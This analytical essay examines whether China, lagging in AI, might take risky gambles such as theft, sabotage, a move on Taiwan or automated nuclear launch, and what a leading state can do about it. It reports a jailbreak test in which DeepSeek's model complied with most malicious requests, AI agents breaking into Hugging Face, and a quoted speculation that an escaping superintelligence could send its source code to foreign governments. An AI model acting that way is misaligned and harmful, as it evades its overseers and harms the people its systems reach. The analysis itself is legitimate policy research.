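Critics suspect that Beijing is stalling. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese political scientist quoted by HeadTopics, believes that Xi's goal in the year's three summits was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". The talks are consistent with both sincere worry about AI and a plan to catch up while relations stay calm. But a government that expected to lose permanently within months would gain little by delaying, so if Kuo is right, Xi probably thinks delay helps China or at least doesn't hurt it.

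### Sorting China's conduct

The table sorts this conduct into risk-taking, ordinary competition and accommodation.

| Conduct | Main dates | Best description | Why people disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing domestic chips and buying few American ones | From 2022 | Ordinary competition | It could reflect confidence, or an expectation of worse embargoes |
| Smuggling and renting chips | From 2022 | Ordinary competition, partly illegal | American officials treat it as a security threat |
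| Training on American models' outputs | From about 2024 | Ordinary competition, possibly theft | It can copy abilities without the safeguards |
| Releasing open models | Mostly from 2025 | Ordinary competition | Nobody can recall a dangerous model |
| Rare-earth controls | April and October 2025 | Risk-taking | China had a strong hand and expected a deal |
| AI dialogue | From September 2026 | Accommodation | It may be a way to gain time |

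China's only clear case of risk-taking came while the gap in models seemed to be closing, and its clearest accommodation came in the autumn of 2026, when the gap may have been widening. If falling behind made China reckless, we would expect the opposite. But two episodes are far too few to show a pattern, and the trade truce is a simpler explanation for China's restraint in 2026.

American agencies reported in 2024 that a Chinese hacking group, which they call Volt Typhoon, had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently to prepare for sabotage in a war. This covert operation is riskier than anything in the table, but it started well before the chip controls, so a lag in AI can't have caused it.

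### Safety practice in the two countries

If falling behind leads developers to cut corners, Chinese developers should be taking fewer precautions than American ones, and independent assessments mostly find that they are. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded eight developers on their safety practices. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Three Chinese developers, Z.AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, received grades in the D range.

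Tests of models suggest the same. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tested models using a common technique for getting around safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The department also runs the chip controls, so the center isn't a neutral judge, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

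It is less clear that lagging causes the difference. Two American developers, Meta and xAI, also received grades in the D range, so nationality alone does not explain the results. All five low-scoring companies trailed the best models at the time, which fits the idea that followers cut corners on safety. But a single cause, such as having less money or being younger, could also make a company both fall behind and neglect safety.

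Developers also earn higher grades for voluntary policies and public disclosure, which the institute acknowledged are less common in Chinese corporate culture. China relies more on law, and since August 2023 developers have had to pass a government security assessment before offering many chatbots to the public. These assessments focus heavily on political content and less on whether a model could help someone make a weapon or could escape control, so a Chinese developer can comply fully and still do little of what the institute measures.

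Lagging could also make developers less cautious without making them desperate. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab told the Wall Street Journal that researchers in American laboratories may see more dangerous behaviour because their models are more advanced. Some Chinese engineers regard an AI catastrophe as a distant problem because their own models are less advanced. If this is the main cause of reduced caution, their precautions should improve as their models do, whereas a developer that cuts corners to win would drop more precautions as it got closer to winning.

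A little evidence supports the more hopeful view. Tang told Z.AI's employees that the company would spend billions of dollars on safety, including research into how AI systems make decisions. But the company also wants to build self-improving AI, so outsiders should wait to see whether it keeps this promise.

American developers got better safety grades, but the worst known accidents of 2026 still involved their systems. The roughly 700 AI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, ran on OpenAI's technology. The same mistake can do more damage at a laboratory with more capable systems, so a laboratory that takes more precautions is not necessarily less dangerous.

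### The argument that China is a peaking power

Even if China's leaders aren't alarmed about AI alone, they might feel that their country's whole rise is ending, as Hal Brands and Michael Beckley argue in *Danger Zone* (2022). They think the most dangerous state is one that has risen quickly, grown ambitious and then begun to stall, because its leaders see that their chances will soon shrink. China's population has started to fall, its debts are high, its productivity growth has slowed, and more of its neighbours cooperate against it. Brands and Beckley compare China to Germany before 1914 and Japan before 1941, and expected the danger to be greatest in the 2020s.

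Beckley added more cases in *The Peril of Peaking Powers* (2023) and found that great powers whose long booms ended in a sharp slowdown tended to repress dissent at home and expand abroad. MacDonald and Parent found that declining powers usually retrench, but they counted states that dropped in the ranking of great powers, and a country can slow down badly without dropping. China has slowed without dropping, so it resembles Beckley's cases more closely.

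Critics dispute that China's leaders think they have peaked. Oriana Skylar Mastro and Derek Scissors argue in *China Hasn't Reached the Peak of Its Power* (2022) that Chinese military strength will keep growing, which gives Beijing a reason to wait. Evan Medeiros contends in *The Delusion of "Peak China"* (2024) that Xi sees the country's problems as obstacles in its continuing rise. The historical cases are also questionable. Germany's economy was still growing strongly in 1914, and its leaders feared Russia's rise more than a slowdown at home.

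Outside economists' forecasts matter here only if China's leaders believe them. The evidence from chips favours the critics, because a government that feared its best years were ending would be unlikely to wait for a domestic chip industry that may need a decade to catch up. Even if China's leaders are patient about AI, they might be impatient about Taiwan, where their ambitions are older and more specific.

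AI offers China a way to escape the slowdown, since robots and software could replace some of its missing workers. Xi told the Shanghai conference that AI would speed the shift to new sources of growth. But if his government comes to depend on AI for that growth, an embargo that holds back China's AI would be a much greater loss than an embargo on an ordinary product.

Xi's own position suggests he would be cautious. He abolished the presidential term limit in 2018 and began a third term as party leader in 2022, and no obvious rival could use a lag in AI to remove him. His purges of the armed forces make it harder to judge how secure he is. In January 2026 the government announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the country's most senior general, which could be a sign of Xi's control or of his distrust. Even an insecure Chinese leader might not gamble abroad. M. Taylor Fravel found in *Strong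 Borders, Secure Nation* (2008) that China's leaders more often compromised over disputed territory when they faced unrest at home.

### How Beijing could misread an American lead

Beijing may be calm partly because of doubts about the technology. Influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that larger language models will lead to superintelligence, according to Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (2025), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, found prominent Chinese scientists who favoured other approaches, such as AI that learns by acting in the physical world. Xi's own view is unknown. The regulator's warning about sudden leaps in intelligence shows that at least some officials take the possibility seriously, though they did not name the technology they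 expect to cause one.

If the sceptics are wrong, Chinese leaders could underestimate a growing American lead for years. Delaney warns that they might put their limited computing power into other designs and be taken by surprise. Public test scores could make the gap look smaller than it is, and American laboratories may have stronger models that they haven't released. Underestimating the lead would keep the peace at first, but Beijing could then discover the whole gap at once, with little time left to bargain and a strong motive for preventive action.

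Delaney estimates a roughly 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. This is compatible with Chan's view that Beijing does not aim for AGI today, because Delaney is estimating what Chinese leaders would come to believe as the technology improves.

Beijing could also overestimate the American lead. American companies have reasons to exaggerate what their models can do, and American politicians speak of winning the AI race as if it had a definite end. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a Chinese lead would pose a grave danger to the world and that the United States should try to slow China down. A Chinese official could reasonably read this as evidence that Washington expects a decisive advantage soon, whether or not it does.

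An accident would be the hardest event to interpret. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company the way OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, Chinese officials would have to decide within hours whether it was a failed experiment or the start of an attack. The incident channel is supposed to help, but a warning from the US government would calm Chinese officials only if they believed it.

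## Whether a lagging state has a gamble worth taking

Desperate leaders still need an option that might work. Germany had its submarines in 1917 and Japan had a strong fleet in 1941, but it is less clear what a state behind in AI could do. It could try to catch up, slow the leader down, or protect itself while staying behind. The table gives rough judgements on six options, assuming both states have nuclear weapons.

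| Option | Aim | Chance of success | Cost of failure | Can the laggard undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploying unsafe AI | Catch up | Low | Accidents, at worst loss of control | Usually, until an accident happens |
| Theft | Catch up | High for a partial gain, low for overtaking | Sanctions, lost access to the leader's technology | Yes |
| Covert sabotage | Slow the leader | Moderate, for a short delay | Retaliation, perhaps escalation | Partly |
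| Attack on data centres | Slow the leader | Low for a lasting delay | War between nuclear powers | No |
| Move against Taiwan's chip industry | Slow the leader | High for stopping production, low for capturing it | War and a collapse in trade | A blockade yes, an invasion no |
| Automated nuclear launch | Protect its deterrent | Fairly high | Accidental nuclear war | In peacetime yes, in a crisis perhaps not |

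Deploying AI without proper testing saves less time than it seems to. Suppose a developer is seven months behind and spends two months testing each model. If it stops testing, it releases its next model two months sooner and is five months behind, but skipping tests on later models doesn't narrow the gap further. Haste would help more if it sped up research, for instance if the laggard let AI agents run its experiments with little supervision and the leader did not, but that kind of haste is also the most likely to end in loss of control.

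An AI might even offer to help a lagging state. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Lukas Gloor, who suggests that a superintelligent system trying to escape its developers could send its source code to foreign governments, "ideally ones who have little to lose and a lot to gain".

Stealing a model is cheap and has already worked in part, if we count distillation. But a copied model at best lets the thief catch up until the leader's next release. That may be enough for a state that mainly wants to avoid domination, but it is a poor strategy for one that wants to win.

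Stuxnet is a well-known precedent for sabotage. This malicious software, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran soon replaced them. AI developers save copies of a model throughout training, so shutting down a data centre for a day might delay them by little more than a day. Secretly corrupting the model would do more harm, because the developer might not notice for months. Even so, to close a seven-month gap by sabotage alone, a laggard would have to delay every leading American company by seven months.

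### Taiwan and automated launch

Taiwan makes around 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips. China could try to capture the factories or stop their output from reaching the United States. Capture would probably fail, because the factories depend on foreign machines, spare parts and chemicals, and on engineers who might flee. Stopping production would be much easier, and China would lose fewer of these chips than the United States would because of American export controls. But China would still lose new supplies of the American-designed chips that its companies rent and smuggle, since Taiwan makes those too.

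The effect on the AI gap would be slow. The United States would keep its existing data centres, and with them most of its roughly 16-fold advantage in computing power. It also makes some advanced chips in Arizona. A war over Taiwan would therefore be an extremely damaging way to stop the gap from widening, and AI is unlikely to be the main reason for one. Rendall and colleagues argue more modestly that an AI race would add to existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

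Handing nuclear decisions to machines could reassure a weaker government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike, as the Soviet Perimeter system was meant to, but it would not narrow the AI gap. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that several countries have given assurances that they will not hand over these decisions, but doubt that every nuclear power would keep to them.

They also warn that an AI system might miss things that people grasp intuitively, that an adversary might manipulate it, and that officials might trust it too much in a crisis. They cite the political scientist Kenneth Payne, who thinks that a machine programmed to assume its opponents were rational might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. A lagging state would also have weaker AI with which to automate its deterrent, even though it would be the state most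 tempted to do so.

### Why the leader may be likelier to attack

RAND researchers have studied the most violent options in detail. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether the arrival of AGI could tempt states into preventive war. Their framework, which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes in *Import AI 430*, has four variables:

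- the kind of shift in power that leaders expect
- how well the available preventive strategies would work
- what those strategies would cost
- whether leaders think that conflict with the rival is inevitable, including the possibility that a stronger rival would make excessive demands without fighting

Burdette and Demelash analysed three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also found that a state would be more likely to start a preventive war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, has the same findings.

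Their second and third variables suggest why. A laggard that wants to prevent a monopoly has to attack a more advanced programme before anyone knows whether that programme will succeed. A leader that already has AGI knows what it would lose if its rival caught up. Its target is weaker, and its AI might help it find hidden laboratories or limit retaliation. LawAI, a research institute, similarly argues in a commentary that the only country with AGI could use it to design new weapons, pilot millions of drones and overwhelm its adversaries' cyber defences, and might launch a war of conquest before its rivals obtained AGI.

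If so, a state that is behind has more reason to fear an attack than to launch one, at least once the leader has AGI. That fear could itself be dangerous, because a government that expected the leader to strike might put its nuclear forces on alert or act first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, adds that catastrophic risks from AI, including preventive war, could arise at many stages, some long after a state has developed AGI.

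Beliefs also matter in the RAND analysis, which finds the risk of attack highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead. The risk falls if AI spreads slowly enough for other states to catch up. Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments, because explaining how powerful AI might become would help leaders prepare for it but also give them a reason to attack.

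### Doubts about war between nuclear powers

Rendall and colleagues agree that states have fought preventive wars when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage, but they give several reasons to doubt that states would do so over AI. Superintelligence is still hypothetical, and policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not destroy a rival's programme. Bombing might do more damage, but China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over an activity that looks harmless.

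They make an important exception. A state might accept some risk of nuclear war, as the United States did over the missiles in Cuba, to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They think this would be most likely if the rival's best AI systems were visibly going through an intelligence explosion, because the rival's AI development would no longer look harmless and scepticism about superintelligence would no longer hold leaders back.

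Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, gives a different reason for calm: a lagging state with nuclear weapons would not be defenceless. Before 1945, a country usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities, so large armies and economies gave the best protection. Nuclear weapons ended that advantage. Fearon considers North Korea quite secure against invasion, even though it has a tiny economy and about 7 percent of the population of the United States.

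Fearon doubts that AGI could reverse this, and not only because nobody could test a disarming first strike:

- A cyberattack on nuclear command systems would wear off, so the attacker would have to follow it quickly with physical strikes or overthrow the government.
- If AI made submarines easy to find at sea, states could move them to large lakes, such as Lake Baikal in Russia or Lake Qinghai in China.
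- A missile shield would encourage rivals to use other means of delivery. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because of its concerns about American missile defence.

Fearon admits that his argument would fail if AI could control the minds of a country's leaders. He also expects that if AI weakened existing nuclear forces, states would build more and different ones. He thinks this buildup would bring its own dangers, and that fear of a first strike could make a crisis worse. He also thinks an early lead in military AI could help a state seize or defend territory that is not vital to its opponent. His example is a Chinese attack on Taiwan that begins by disabling American forces in the region. If China's leaders expected the United States to gain these advantages first, they might think they were losing their chance to take Taiwan, even though their own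 survival was not in doubt.

A laggard that trusts its deterrent has less reason to gamble, but nuclear weapons also give a weaker state a way to pressure a stronger one. Fearon compares older conflicts between great powers to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win, and nuclear crises to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger rival. A laggard that wanted to take a large risk might therefore do better by escalating a territorial dispute than by bombing data centres.

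### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Attacks on nuclear facilities are the closest precedent for attacks on AI programmes. About 30 states have explored building nuclear weapons, and rivals have deliberately attacked the nuclear facilities of at least five countries: Germany, Iraq, Iran, Israel and Syria. In the main cases, apart from Stuxnet, the attacker was usually ahead.

| Attack | Which side was ahead | Result |
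|---|---|---|
| Allies on a German-run heavy-water plant in Norway, 1943–44 | Attackers, though they feared they were behind | Production stopped |
| Iran on Iraq's Osirak reactor, 1980 | Neither had a bomb | Little damage |
| Israel on Osirak, 1981 | Attacker | Reactor destroyed, but Iraq expanded a secret programme |
| Iraq on Iran's Bushehr reactors, 1984–88 | Neither had a bomb | Heavy damage |
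| American-led coalition on Iraq, 1991 | Attackers | Many sites hit, others missed |
| Iraq on Israel's Dimona reactor, 1991 | Target | Missiles missed |
| Israel on a Syrian reactor, 2007 | Attacker | Reactor destroyed |
| Israel and the United States on Iran, 2025 | Attackers | Heavy damage, with the lasting effect in dispute |

Iraq in 1991 is the only clear case of a laggard attacking a state that already had nuclear weapons. The attack failed, and Iraq had less to lose than a state at peace because the coalition was already bombing it heavily. No state has tried to bomb the weapons programme of a rival with a large nuclear arsenal.

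In a 2010 statistical study, Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps examined when states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of countries without nuclear weapons between 1941 and 2000. They found that states were more likely to do so when the two countries had fought each other before, when the target was highly autocratic, and when their foreign policy interests diverged. The United States and China fought in Korea and disagree about a great deal, so some of these conditions are present today. But because none of the targets had nuclear weapons, the study doesn't show how a state would treat a rival that could retaliate with them.

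American officials debated a strike on China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964, when the United States was far ahead and China had no bomb. In July 1963 John F. Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet Union would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action, but Khrushchev showed no interest. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, then argued that a few Chinese bombs would not change the balance of power much, and that China could rebuild after an attack. In September 1964 Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. China tested one a month later. In 1969 Soviet officials asked the Americans how they would react to a Soviet strike on Chinese nuclear sites, but the Soviet Union did not attack either.

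An AI programme would be an even less attractive target for bombing, because its owners can move the software elsewhere, its data centres also serve ordinary businesses, and the lagging state would be attacking a stronger one. These cases give less reassurance about covert sabotage, because the attacker can hope to avoid blame and a single success may seem worth the risk.

### What war games and game models add

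No state has yet faced a rival on the verge of superintelligence, so researchers have simulated the situation in Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which teams play governments and AI companies. Its designers drew on facilitators' experience of running 43 games over four years. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports that governments in the game that believed they were falling behind sometimes took military action to stop the leader from deploying a transformative AI system. The designers said this concern had grown over time. Interruptions to the chip supply slowed progress but didn't stop it, and they made relations less stable, which fits the doubts above about a move against Taiwan.

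In RAND's "The Day After AGI" exercises, participants play the president's most senior national security advisers, meeting as the Principals Committee, and recommend an American response to an AI emergency. In one scenario, the United States lags behind China in AI-enabled cyberattack. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the results of another scenario, "Two Moonshots". Participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on what they took "AGI" to mean. Those who thought AGI would give an advantage to the first state to build it wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures.

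This matches the RAND finding that beliefs about AGI affect the risk of attack. Also, a government that bypasses its normal procedures loses some of the people who might point out that a gamble is bad.

Role-play is good for finding options that planners had overlooked and for showing where officials would disagree or run out of time. It cannot be used to estimate how likely an attack is, because the designers decide who is behind and which moves are possible, and players may be more willing to experiment with war than real leaders, who would face the consequences of losing. When Americans play China, their choices also reveal more about what Americans expect of China than about how Beijing would act.

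Mathematical models avoid some of these problems but depend on the payoffs their designers choose. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. In the paper's model, mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but the stable outcome is mutual sabotage. These invented scores for one player show why.

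| | Rival cooperates | Rival sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Sabotage | 4 | 1 |

Sabotage scores one point more whatever the other state does, so both states choose it and get 1 each instead of the 3 they would get if neither did. Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and each makes the competition worse. The result for repeated play is surprising because repetition often helps players cooperate by letting them punish betrayal.

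Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds the cumulative dangers of AI, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation. In the example, suppose each state that chooses sabotage adds a shared danger that takes 1.5 points from both players. Sabotaging a cooperative rival is then worth 2.5 points, less than the 3 from cooperating. If the rival sabotages, cooperating yields −1.5 points and retaliating yields −2, so each state does better by cooperating whatever the other does.

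An earlier model, RAND's *A prisoner's dilemma in the race to artificial general intelligence* (2025), also treats the decision to accelerate as a trade-off between the perceived benefits of being first and the perceived risks.

### What the leader controls

The leader can make most of a laggard's gambles less attractive. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller sorts the ways to avert an attack into three groups: making it unlikely to succeed, threatening to punish it, and giving the rival something to lose. Against covert sabotage, the leader has to rely mainly on the first and third.

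Secrecy makes theft and sabotage harder, but it also leaves the rival guessing. Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that the main danger is a long period before AGI in which states are unsure of each other's capabilities and intentions, and that faster, more open progress could make miscalculation less likely. Complete secrecy is probably impossible anyway. Delaney expects China to follow American projects closely and thinks American security is too weak to prevent it. The worst position may be partial secrecy, in which a rival knows a large project exists but has to guess how close it is to success. A leader could protect its models and algorithms while being more open about its intentions and safety tests.

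Assurances are easy to give but hard to make credible because of the commitment problem. Shared benefits are more convincing because the laggard receives them now. Brundage suggests giving preferential access to some findings about AI capabilities, and early access to commercial products, to states that follow agreed safety and security standards. He would also penalize states that don't, including by ending chip exports to them and remotely disabling chips they had already bought.

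The scores from the sabotage game illustrate how much the leader might need to share. Suppose an agreement would freeze the AI gap, so that the leader gets 4 from cooperation and the laggard only 2. The laggard would still prefer sabotage, which is worth 2.5 with the shared danger included. If the leader gives the laggard benefits worth 0.6 points, the laggard gets 2.6 and the leader 3.4, and both do better by keeping the agreement. But a leader that expected to dominate soon might value its advantage far above 4 and refuse to share any.

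The leader can also make its AI industry harder to disable. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, fortified data centres with spare capacity, so that AGI development does not depend on a few vulnerable sites. Frelinger and Mueller propose a broader version called "AGI Rideout", which draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. When a country's weapons could survive a first strike, its leaders did not have to launch them at the first warning, and its rival had less to gain from striking.

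AGI Rideout aims to avoid a strategic disaster however AI develops and to keep as many long-term options open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down. The United States would make AI infrastructure more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. Frelinger and Mueller wrote with American interests in mind, but a lagging state could adopt much of their strategy. If it could survive the leader's best weapons, it would have less need to stop the leader from building them.

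Unlike an assurance, resilience does not require either side to trust the other. It works best against bombing and open cyberattacks. It does little to stop a laggard from stealing models or cutting corners in its own laboratories. Spare data centres also would not help a developer that had unknowingly copied a corrupted model to all of them.
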